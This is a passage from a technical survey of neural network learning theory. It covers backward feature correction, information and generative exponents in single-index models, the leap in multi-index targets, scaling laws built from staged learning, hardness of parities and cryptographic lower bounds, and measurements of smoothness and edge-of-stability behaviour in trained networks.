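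The depth $L$ must be $o(\log\log d)$, meaning it grows more slowly than $\log\log d$. For $d$ equal to a million, $\log\log d$ is about 2.6, and it reaches 10 only when $d$ has more than 9,500 digits. This condition keeps terms such as $2^{L2^L}$ in the running time polynomial in $d$. That term is about 17 million for $L=3$ and $1.8\times10^{19}$ for $L=4$, and the running time may contain a higher power of it.

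The simplified theorem also limits the target's width to $k_\ell\le d^{1/C^{\ell+C_1}}$ for integers $C>C_1\ge2$. Even with the smallest possible values, $C=3$ and $C_1=2$, a second layer with two neurons requires $d\ge2^{81}$, about $2.4\times10^{24}$.

A more general version has separate conditions on width and on the information gap, but it is just as impractical. For normal inputs, $\alpha_2/\alpha_3$ must be at least $(\log(d/\varepsilon))^8$, even with the smallest value allowed for an unspecified constant. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the third layer can contribute at most about $2\times10^{-8}$, so a learner could ignore it. The third layer matters only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-12}$, where the sample size, which grows like $d/\varepsilon^6$, exceeds $10^{74}$.

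The theorem therefore shows that learning layered features can turn a super-polynomial problem into a polynomial one, but it gives no useful information about training at realistic sizes. However, some information gap may be necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments in which training failed without one, even though a layered network had generated the labels.

The algorithm also differs from ordinary SGD. Besides the stages and the singular value decompositions, it adds noise, reduces weight decay as the loss falls, and runs a grid search over the $\alpha_\ell$ and the connections between layers. Allen-Zhu and Li say the stages only simplify the analysis, and they found nearly identical accuracy in practice when all layers trained from the start.

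### Layer-by-layer and joint training in experiments

To test whether real networks need backward correction, they trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They first trained only the lowest $\ell$ layers, then froze some or all of these layers and trained the rest of the network. The table gives test accuracy in percent for single networks.

| Training | $\ell=5$ | $\ell=9$ | $\ell=13$ | $\ell=21$ |
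|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest $\ell$ layers only | 58.5 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Freeze all $\ell$, train the rest | 72.7 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| Freeze all but the top 4 of them, train the rest | 79.9 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Freeze all but the top 8 of them, train the rest | – | 79.9 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| Train all layers | 79.6 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

Freezing nine layers that had been trained alone lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and letting the top eight of them keep training restored it. With purely layer-by-layer training, moderately wide image classifiers stopped improving after about three layers.

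These results show that features trained without higher layers are worse for a deep network, but the cause may not be overfitting to high-degree terms. The same pattern would appear if a layer trained to support a simple classifier discarded information that deeper layers could have used.

The evidence that corrections are small has a similar weakness. A neuron's weights before and after correction had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.97. But in the run that trained all layers, a penalty kept the lower layers close to their earlier weights. The high correlation therefore shows that good features exist near the old ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would stay near them.

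Image classification results give some support to the information gap assumption. On CIFAR10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of images correctly, and going from depth 7 to depth 8 added less than one percentage point. These diminishing returns resemble the gap the theorem assumes but are far milder than the ratios it requires.

Networks with a quadratic activation also performed well on CIFAR10, with one reaching 94.7% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the same architecture with ReLU and 89.8% for the best kernel method in the comparison. However, Allen-Zhu and Li used $z+0.1z^2$ instead of $z^2$ and normalised the result to make training stable.

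### Later results on layered targets

Later work mostly fixes the depth and obtains explicit exponents. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets $g(p(x))$ with normal inputs, where $p$ has degree $k$ and $g$ has degree $q$. For a large class of polynomials $p$, a three-layer network needs about $d^k$ samples, while kernel methods need order $d^{kq}$. With $d=100$, $k=2$ and $q=3$, these are $10^4$ and $10^{12}$. Training proceeds one layer at a time. The lower layers recover $p$ before the output layer fits $g$, so the proof does not need backward correction.

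*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends this approach to $r$ quadratic features. One gradient step on about $d^4$ samples recovers the space they span. Fitting a degree-$p$ function of them then takes $r^{O(p)}$ more samples, regardless of $d$. The same features can be reused for another target built from them.

Depth can help even when a shallower network finds the relevant directions in the input. In one example from *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), the hidden features are nonlinear functions of about $\sqrt d$ directions. A two-layer network can find these directions with somewhat more than $d^{1.5}$ samples, but it must then fit a complicated function of them. A three-layer network can also learn the nonlinear features, so about $d^{1.5}$ samples are enough to learn the whole target. For $d=10{,}000$, that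 is about a million samples. With order $d^2$ samples, or about a hundred million, a kernel method learns only the part of the target of degree 2 or less.

Results for arbitrary depth remain scarce, according to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), which studies data generated by a layered grammar instead of a polynomial. It describes a theorem from *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), in which deep networks learn layered targets if the training algorithm also receives the correct intermediate results. This avoids the main difficulty in *Backward Feature Correction*, where the hidden features affect the data only through one number per input. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (February 2026) still called it a central open problem to explain depth's computational advantage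 rigorously and quantitatively.

*Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (October 2026) also studies the interaction between layers. It models training as a sequence of spectral problems, in which each layer selects features from the leading directions of a matrix. When layers are trained one at a time, the matrix for a lower layer depends only on that layer's inputs and the labels. In joint training, it also depends on what the upper layers have learned, which can make a previously undetectable lower feature detectable. This feedback is stronger than in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, which covers only corrections to features that are already nearly right. But the model is a simplified substitute for gradient training, and its results do not give the number of steps SGD needs.

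## How the target function sets the training time

The same network can learn one target quickly and another hardly at all, even if the smoothness constants are similar. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a single ReLU neuron on 5,000-dimensional inputs, using a fresh batch of 15,000 examples at every step. The labels depended on the input only through $z$, its component along one unknown direction. The neuron partly aligned with that direction within a few steps when the labels were $\tanh z$, but it learned nothing when they were proportional to $z^3-3z$.

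### One relevant direction

Theorists call such a target a single-index model. The input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates and the label is $y=g(z)$ with $z=\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1. The difficulty of finding $\theta$ depends on how $g$ splits into Hermite polynomials,

$$h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\ \dots$$

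For standard normal $z$, the polynomials $h_1(z),h_2(z),\dots$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Any $g$ with finite variance is a constant plus $\sum_j u_jh_j$, where $u_j=\mathbb E[g(z)h_j(z)]$. The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $u_j\ne0$. It is 1 for ReLU, the sigmoid and $z^3$, and 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$. Subtracting $3z$ from $z^3$ removes the $h_1$ part and raises $k$ from 1 to 3.

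Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, train one neuron $g(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $\|w\|=1$. Its population squared loss depends only on the overlap $r=\langle w,\theta\rangle$:

$$R(w)=2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-r^j).$$

Near $r=0$ the slope is of order $r^{k-1}$. A random start has an overlap $r$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.032 for $d=1{,}000$. For $g=h_3$ the gradient there has length $6r^2\approx0.006$. If a theorem guarantees only a gradient below 0.01, that guarantee is therefore met before training begins, even though the neuron has almost no overlap with $\theta$. The smoothness constant of this population loss does not depend on $d$, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

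### The slow start

With step size $\eta$, the overlap $r$ grows on average by about a constant times $\eta r^{k-1}$ per step. For $k=1$ this is a constant amount per step. For $k=2$ the overlap grows by a constant factor per step, so it takes order $(\log d)/\eta$ steps to become large. For $k=3$ the first doubling of $r$ takes half of the total time and the second takes a quarter, which is why the loss stays flat for so long and then falls suddenly. For any $k\ge3$, the overlap takes order $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$ steps to become large.

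Larger steps would shorten the search, but the noise in single-example gradients limits the step size. After $T$ steps, noise has moved the overlap by about $\eta\sqrt T$. Keeping this below the initial $1/\sqrt d$ requires $\eta\le1/\sqrt{dT}$, and substituting the largest allowed $\eta$ into $T=d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$ gives $T=d^{k-1}$.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD needs order $d$ samples for $k=1$, order $d\log d$ for $k=2$ (their upper bound has one more logarithm) and order $d^{k-1}$, up to logarithms, for $k\ge3$. With $d=1{,}000$, the last rate gives about $10^6$ samples for $k=3$ and $10^{12}$ for $k=5$. Once the overlap passes any fixed level, order $d$ further samples are enough for every $k$. In their simulations with $d=3{,}000$ and $g(z)=z^3-3z$, SGD used almost all its data on the search when it started at random, but converged quickly from an overlap of 0.5.

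Their theorem assumes that the neuron already has the right $g$, that each step rescales $w$ to length 1, and that the initial overlap is positive. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove the lower bound for ordinary one-pass SGD on two-layer networks, whose width may be polynomial in $d$. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to a neuron's weights. When the signal is weak, these updates behave like a random walk with no preferred direction, so the overlap stays near $1/\sqrt d$.

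The result covers bounded targets, step sizes up to about $1/\sqrt d$ and the correlation loss $-yf(x)$. This loss has nearly the same gradient as half the squared error while the output $f$ is small. The bounded target $z^2e^{-z^2}$ is smooth but has $k=4$, so SGD needs about $10^9$ examples at $d=1{,}000$. For deep networks, Barzilai and Shamir also have to assume that rare large gradients do not dominate training.

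The information exponent applies when examples are drawn independently at random. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the exponent no longer predicts how SGD performs if the learner can choose its inputs during training.

### Using the same examples twice

With squared loss, the expected gradient depends on the labels only through averages of the form $\mathbb E[y\,q(x)]$, called correlational queries. Efficient algorithms that use only noisy versions of these averages need about $d^{k/2}$ samples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that SGD on a smoothed loss reaches this rate. For $k=5$ and $d=1{,}000$, that is about $3\times10^7$ samples, compared with $10^{12}$ without smoothing.

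Transforming the labels can help much more. If $y=z^3-3z$, then $\mathbb E[yz]=0$ but $\mathbb E[y^3z]=324$, so cubing the labels reduces the information exponent from 3 to 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $k^\star$ as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For polynomials, $k^\star$ is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026).

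For some targets, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent to 2. With $y=z^2e^{-z^2}$, almost every label that occurs comes from two values of $z^2$, one below 1 and one above. The average of $z^2$ given the label is exactly 1, the same as its average without the label. No function of the label therefore correlates with $h_2(z)$, and $k^\star=4$.

SGD can transform labels by itself if it uses an example twice. Let the neuron have activation $\phi$. With the correlation loss, one step on $(x,y)$ changes the neuron's input on that same example by

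$$\eta\,y\,\phi'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\|x\|^2.$$

Since $\|x\|^2$ is about $d$, a step size of order $1/d$ shifts the input to $\phi'$ on the same example by an amount of order $y$. The next gradient on that example contains $y$ times $\phi'$ at the shifted input, which is a non-linear function of $y$. On a fresh example the shift is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so one-pass SGD gets almost none of this effect.

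Dandi and colleagues prove that two gradient steps on the same batch, whose size is proportional to $d$, are enough to reach a non-zero overlap with the direction $\theta$ for targets such as $h_3$. For $h_4$ and other even targets, no fixed number of steps is enough, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ produce the same labels. A non-zero overlap does not imply a small loss.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) also bounds the population loss. Its two-layer network learns any polynomial that depends on a single direction of the input using order $d$ samples and steps, up to logarithms. Other targets take order $d^{k^\star-1}$ samples and steps when $k^\star\ge2$. The table gives orders of magnitude for $d=1{,}000$, without constants or extra logarithms. The last column gives the rate of a special-purpose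 algorithm by Damian and colleagues.

| $g(z)$ | $k$ | One-pass SGD | $k^\star$ | SGD with reuse | Special algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | $10^3$ | 1 | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $7\times10^3$ | 2 | $7\times10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $10^6$ | 1 | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $10^9$ | 2 | $7\times10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | $10^9$ | 4 | $10^9$ | $10^6$ |

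Lee and colleagues' algorithm differs from ordinary training in that it draws a new batch every two steps, trains the layers one after the other, pulls the weights part of the way back after each pair of steps, and uses specially randomised polynomial activations. For a polynomial target and a population loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is the larger of $d\varepsilon^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-8}$, times logarithms and a constant exponential in the polynomial's degree. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the second term is $10^8$, so the number of samples grows nearly linearly in $d$ only when $d$ exceeds a million.

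The benefit of reuse also appears in less artificial training. In an experiment with 1,024 ReLU neurons and the target $h_3$, full-batch gradient descent reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to $d$. One-pass SGD used far more data and did not even find the direction.

Altering the loss can have the same effect as reuse, because one-pass SGD can then work on transformed labels directly. Neither method removes the factor $\log d$ for even targets such as $z^2$. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, remove it by combining many passes with truncation. For $y=z^2$, minimising the correlation loss over unit vectors amounts to finding the leading eigenvector of

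$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

On average, $A$ has eigenvalue 6 along $\theta$ and 2 in every other direction. With $d=1{,}000$ and $n=4{,}000$, the largest label is typically about 13.4, and that example alone contributes about $2\times13.4\times1{,}000/4{,}000=6.7$ in its own direction. This is larger than 6, so it can hide $\theta$. The largest label grows with $\log n$, so gradient descent fails if $n$ grows more slowly than $d\log d$.

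If both the target and the neuron use $z^2$ capped at 8, the contribution is at most 4. Kovačević and colleagues prove that for a large enough fixed cap $M$, full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss recovers $\theta$ exactly from order $d$ samples. It starts from tiny weights, needs order $\log d$ steps to find the direction, and then converges exponentially. One-pass SGD still needs order $d\log d$ samples for the capped target, at least with step sizes up to order $1/d$. At $d=1{,}000$, the $\log d$ factor that full-batch descent avoids is only about 7, while the theorem's sample size contains $M^4$, which is 4,096 for $M=8$. In their simulations with this cap, $n=10d$ samples were enough.

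Two other results limit what the exponents can predict. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can make the direction much harder to find efficiently, even if $k^\star$ is favourable. In *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) give an exact description of multi-pass SGD when $n$ grows in proportion to $d$. They find that it may end in different local optima from full-batch training, with different statistical properties.

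### Several directions: the leap

When a target depends on several directions, learning one can make the next easier. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, each $\pm1$, the target can be written as a sum of products of coordinates. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one product introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that one-pass SGD needs order $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithms.

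| Target | Leap | Steps for $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | $10^2$ |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | $10^2$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $10^6$ |

All three targets have degree 4, so a kernel method needs order $d^4=10^8$ samples for each. SGD learns the first target in stages. The term $x_1$ gives a clear signal from the start. Once a neuron has a large weight on $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ gives a clear signal about $x_2$. In the third target, the signal for each coordinate is proportional to the product of a neuron's other three relevant weights. These weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so the signal is initially only of order $d^{-3/2}$, or 0.001.

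Abbe and colleagues saw a network of 300 neurons learn in stages with $d=100$. The target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, where each product included all the coordinates of the previous one. The test error dropped as SGD found each new group of coordinates, with long plateaus between drops.

For normal inputs, the leap counts Hermite degrees, and for a single direction it equals the information exponent. The general conjecture excludes exceptional choices of the target's coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it only for normal inputs and certain targets, with two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. They also conjectured that reusing data could reduce the sample size no further than $d^{\text{leap}/2}$, but the two-step result of Dandi and colleagues disproves this.

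### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

In large models the loss often falls as a smooth power of training time or data, which seems to conflict with plateaus and sudden drops. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, show how many sudden drops can produce a power law. Their target is

$$f^\star(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{M}a_p\,g(\langle v_p,x\rangle),\qquad a_p\propto p^{-\beta},\quad\beta>\tfrac12,$$

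with perpendicular directions $v_p$ and an even $g$ with $k>2$. One-pass SGD on the squared loss trains both layers of a network with $m$ neurons. It finds direction $p$ after about $p^\beta d^{k/2-1}/\eta$ steps, and the loss then drops by an amount proportional to $a_p^2$. A neuron that has fitted its direction removes that direction from the remaining error, so the other neurons can move towards different ones.

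After the first $p$ drops, the remaining loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{q>p}q^{-2\beta}\approx\frac{p^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1}.$$

Since the time $t$ is proportional to $p^\beta$, the loss falls like $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until the network runs out of neurons, then levels off at order $m^{1-2\beta}$, up to logarithms. For $\beta=0.8$, the two powers are $t^{-0.75}$ and $m^{-0.6}$. With ten times as many steps, the network finds about 18 times as many directions and the loss is divided by 5.6. With the best width for a given amount of computation $mt$, the loss for this $\beta$ falls like $(mt)^{-1/3}$.

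A simulation with $d=2{,}048$ and 1,024 target neurons roughly matched this last slope, although it used exact population gradients instead of SGD. The theorem requires a far larger dimension. With ten target neurons, ten student neurons and a failure probability of 0.01, one of its conditions is that $d$ exceeds about $10^{40}$, even ignoring constant factors. The theorem also shows that the number of student neurons needs to exceed the number of directions to be found by only a logarithmic factor.

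Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study a fixed sample instead of a stream of fresh data. They consider even $g$ with a non-zero $h_2$ part and keep the number of directions fixed as $d$ grows. Direction $i$ becomes detectable at order $i^{2\beta}d$ samples, so for $\beta=0.8$ the tenth direction needs about 40 times as much data as the first. With $n$ samples, the undetected directions leave a loss of order $(n/d)^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$, which is $(n/d)^{-0.375}$ for $\beta=0.8$. A simple spectral method, which they interpret as a limit of gradient descent with small steps, finds the directions at the best possible rate.

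These power laws depend on the assumption that the strengths $a_p$ also follow a power law. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like gains can add up to any decreasing curve. A smooth power law in a real training run is therefore compatible with this mechanism but weak evidence for it.

### Targets that remain hard

A parity is the product of the $\pm1$ coordinates in an unknown set. A few neurons can compute it once the set is known, but finding the set is difficult for any algorithm that sees the data only through averages. In the statistical query (SQ) model, such an algorithm asks for an average $\mathbb E[q(x,y)]$ and receives a value that an adversary may choose anywhere within $\tau$ of it.

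Different parities are uncorrelated, so for any function $q(x)$ with mean square at most 1, the squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore have a correlation above $\tau$, and the adversary can answer 0 for all the others. If the target is a parity of 10 out of 100 coordinates, there are $1.7\times10^{13}$ candidates. With $\tau=0.001$, each query excludes at most a million of them, so the learner may need about 17 million queries. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the SQ bound for parities of $k$ coordinates corresponds to order $d^{k-1}$ samples, and a variant of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradients attains it up to logarithmic factors.

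*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the number of candidate parities to derive a lower bound on the variety of neurons a network must have at initialisation. This helps explain why a network may need many more neurons to learn a target than to represent it.

The SQ bound does not apply to every algorithm. Without label noise, learning a parity means solving linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination can do from little more than $d$ examples. This method fails with noise, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm finds a parity of $k$ coordinates in time $d^{o(k)}$. Strictly, the bound does not cover SGD either, because it assumes adversarial noise, while the noise in SGD comes from random examples. Barzilai and Shamir cite earlier work in which SGD learns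 parities by training a highly artificial network.

One proven hardness result concerns ordinary one-pass SGD with the target $\sin(\langle u,x\rangle)$, where $x$ is normal and $u$ has length $\sqrt d$. This target has information exponent 1, but its linear ($h_1$) part has size only $\sqrt d\,e^{-d/2}$, about $10^{-216}$ for $d=1{,}000$. On a two-layer network with step size at most $1/d$, the loss stays almost unchanged for at least $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps, with high probability. This holds even if the network's neurons compute sines. The bound grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, although at $d=1{,}000$ it is only about 22,000 steps.

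*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parities to prove that gradient descent cannot learn every ReLU network of width proportional to $d$ in polynomially many steps. The result covers full-batch training but not stochastic methods, and it shows only that some hard target exists.

Cryptography gives lower bounds that cover every efficient algorithm. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains that a class of functions is hard to learn if it can express a function that cryptographers assume to be hard to learn. For example, anyone with a public encryption key can encrypt random messages to produce labelled examples of the decryption function. An efficient learner that could predict this function would break the encryption.

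*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes such a result for intersections of $d^c$ halfspaces, for any constant $c>0$. An intersection of halfspaces is a two-layer network of threshold neurons that outputs 1 only if all its hidden neurons do. If no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a certain shortest-vector problem on lattices, then none can learn this class on every distribution. This holds whatever kind of predictor the learner returns, so training a wider network does not avoid it. But Zhao notes that the hard examples come from an encryption scheme, so the theorem does not show that networks are hard to train on practical data.

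*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) studies two simpler targets, decision trees and juntas (functions of only a few coordinates). It assumes that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo an integer, takes subexponential time.

| Result | Main assumptions | Methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| SQ bound for parities | Error of up to $\tau$ in every average, possibly adversarial | Algorithms that see only averages |
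| Barzilai and Shamir, sine target | Normal inputs, correlation loss, $\eta\le1/d$ | One-pass SGD on two-layer networks |
| *Benign Loss Landscapes* | Worst-case target | Gradient descent, including full-batch |
| Intersections of halfspaces | A lattice problem is hard; worst-case distribution | All polynomial-time algorithms |

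## Testing the assumptions and the bounds on trained networks

The step counts rely on fixed smoothness constants and limited gradient noise, and the generalisation arguments give numerical bounds on the generalisation gap. Measurements on trained networks can test these assumptions and bounds.

### Smoothness that grows with the gradient

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, trained a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank text dataset and estimated how fast the gradient changed at points along the way. The local smoothness varied greatly, and it was highest where the gradient was long. They therefore proposed replacing the constant $\beta$ with a limit that grows with the gradient,

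$$\|\nabla^2F(w)\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla F(w)\|,$$

which they call $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness. The W-shaped loss $(1-w^2)^2$ has no finite $\beta$ on the whole line, but it satisfies this condition everywhere with $L_0=10$ and $L_1=2$.

Zhang and colleagues expect something similar in networks because the gradient and the second derivatives contain many of the same products of weights. This argument is incomplete because the gradient also contains the error as a factor, so it is zero when the error is zero. If the two layers of the tiny linear network have separate weights $u$ and $v$, the loss is $(1-uv)^2$. Along the valley $uv=1$ the gradient is zero, but the largest curvature is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is about 20,000 at $u=100$. No finite $L_0$ bounds the curvature along the whole valley, so the condition can hold only in the part of weight space that training visits.

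The measurements also depend on how the network is trained. Zhang and colleagues found a clear relation between smoothness and gradient length in a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR10 only when they used clipped gradients and a large step size. They suggest that without clipping, only small steps avoid divergence, and that these steps keep the weights in a region where the smoothness hardly varies.

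Later work tested the condition on Transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022) estimates the smoothness between consecutive weight vectors $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}=w_t+v$ as

$$\max_{\gamma\in\{1/6,\dots,5/6\}}\frac{\|\nabla F(w_t+\gamma v)-\nabla F(w_t)\|}{\gamma\|v\|},$$

and reports the same relation in a two-layer Transformer during its first five epochs. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) finds it even in a much simplified Transformer.

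In *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (2023), the largest curvature ranges from 2,893 to 27,881 across the listed epochs. A single smoothness constant $\beta$ would have to be at least the highest value, so the safe step size would be about ten times smaller than the lowest value would allow. Leaving out 1% to 3% of the weights reduced the largest curvature by a factor of two to three.

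*Gluon* (Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer its own $L_0$ and $L_1$. The researchers trained a small language model (NanoGPT) and a convolutional image classifier. In every layer the best fit had $L_0$ close to zero, so the local smoothness was nearly proportional to the gradient norm. They estimated the constants from the same training run, so a close fit is not surprising. Stronger evidence is that their theory gave step sizes almost equal to those that other researchers had found by tuning. According to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), the condition fits NanoGPT better when each layer has a norm suited to its role than when all layers use the Euclidean norm.

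### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss with curvature $c>0$, a full gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta c$, so gradient descent converges only when $c<2/\eta$. For $c=20$, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of $-0.8$ and converges, while 0.11 gives $-1.2$ and diverges.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch gradient descent drives networks to this limit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, on 5,000 CIFAR10 images. With $\eta=0.01$, the largest curvature of the training loss rose until it reached 200, which is $2/\eta$. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of largest curvature, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

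Here the curvature stayed at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have grown forever. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size in a similar run from $2/200$ to $2/300$, the curvature rose again to the new limit of 300.

The descent lemma cannot explain this progress. The decrease in loss it guarantees contains the factor $1-\beta\eta/2$, which is zero when $\beta=2/\eta$. Smaller steps would restore the guarantee, but training would take many more of them. In a VGG image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the largest curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With a step size of 0.3, the curvature would start below $2/\eta$, but staying below it throughout would require a step size under 0.0009. The smaller network with cross-entropy loss took 3,700 steps when the step size was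 small enough that the curvature never reached $2/\eta$, compared with 1,000 steps at a larger step size.

With cross-entropy loss, the curvature usually falls at the end of training. The curvature also rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. The weaker rise in wide networks agrees with the kernel regime, where the curvature barely changes. With momentum parameter $\mu$, the stability limit on the curvature becomes $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, which is 380 for $\mu=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$.

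### Why the curvature stops rising

In 2022, Damian and colleagues proposed an explanation called self-stabilisation, which Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, later extended to SGD. Let $x_t$ be the displacement along the direction of largest curvature and $y_t$ the amount by which that curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. To leading order,

$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\Big(p-\frac q2x_t^2\Big).$$

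Here $p$ is the rate at which following the gradient raises the curvature, and $q$ measures how strongly the swings lower it. When the curvature is above the edge, the swings grow until $x_t^2$ exceeds $2p/q$ and the curvature starts to fall. Once it drops below the edge, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. The third derivatives of the loss are what restore stability. The constant $\rho$ bounds these derivatives, but the proofs that use $\rho$ treat them only as a source of error.

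This explanation assumes that the curvature tends to rise. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, addresses why training reaches the edge from an arbitrary start. Litman analyses pairs of consecutive weight vectors and derives a formula for the change in loss at each step. The sum of these changes over the whole run forces the curvature towards $2/\eta$.

Analyses often replace gradient descent with its continuous-time limit, which hides increases in the loss caused by the step size. In a small experiment in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), the standard continuous-time equation predicted a falling loss at steps where gradient descent raised it. A corrected equation that accounts for the step size predicted the increase.

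With SGD, the largest curvature of the full training loss settles below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches make it settle lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches the edge. For a random batch $B$ with loss $\ell_B$, they define batch sharpness as

$$\frac{\mathbb E_B\big[\nabla\ell_B^\top\,(\nabla^2\ell_B)\,\nabla\ell_B\big]}{\mathbb E_B\|\nabla\ell_B\|^2},$$

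the average curvature of each batch's own loss along its own gradient. Suppose a training set has two examples, with losses $50u^2$ and $50v^2$. Their average has curvature 50 in every direction, so full-batch descent is stable up to $\eta=0.04$. With batches of one, each step sees a curvature of 100, and SGD is stable only up to 0.02.

SGD with a constant step size always fluctuates, even on a flat loss, so fluctuations alone do not prove that it is at an edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore increased the step size or reduced the batch size during training. If the batch sharpness had not yet reached $2/\eta$, the fluctuations grew a little and settled. If it had reached that value, the loss rose sharply before training recovered. They saw batch sharpness level off near $2/\eta$ for several architectures, step sizes and batch sizes, on subsets of two image datasets. *Momentum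 Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) uses a similar test to show that SGD with momentum also trains at an edge of stability, whose location depends on the batch size.

Liao and colleagues explain the lower curvature by adding noise of variance $\sigma_u^2$ to the equation for $x_t$. The noise keeps the swings going, so the curvature must sit slightly below $2/\eta$ to damp them. For the curvature to stay constant on average, $x_t^2$ must average $2p/q$. Balancing the damping against the noise then gives

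$$\text{largest curvature}\approx\frac2\eta-\frac{\eta q\sigma_u^2}{4p}.$$

Doubling the batch size halves $\sigma_u^2$. If noise lowers the curvature from 200 to 180, then with a batch twice as large it should lower it only to 190, as long as $p$ and $q$ do not change. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matches measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR10. But $p$ and $q$ are properties of the path, so the formula cannot be used before training to predict the curvature.

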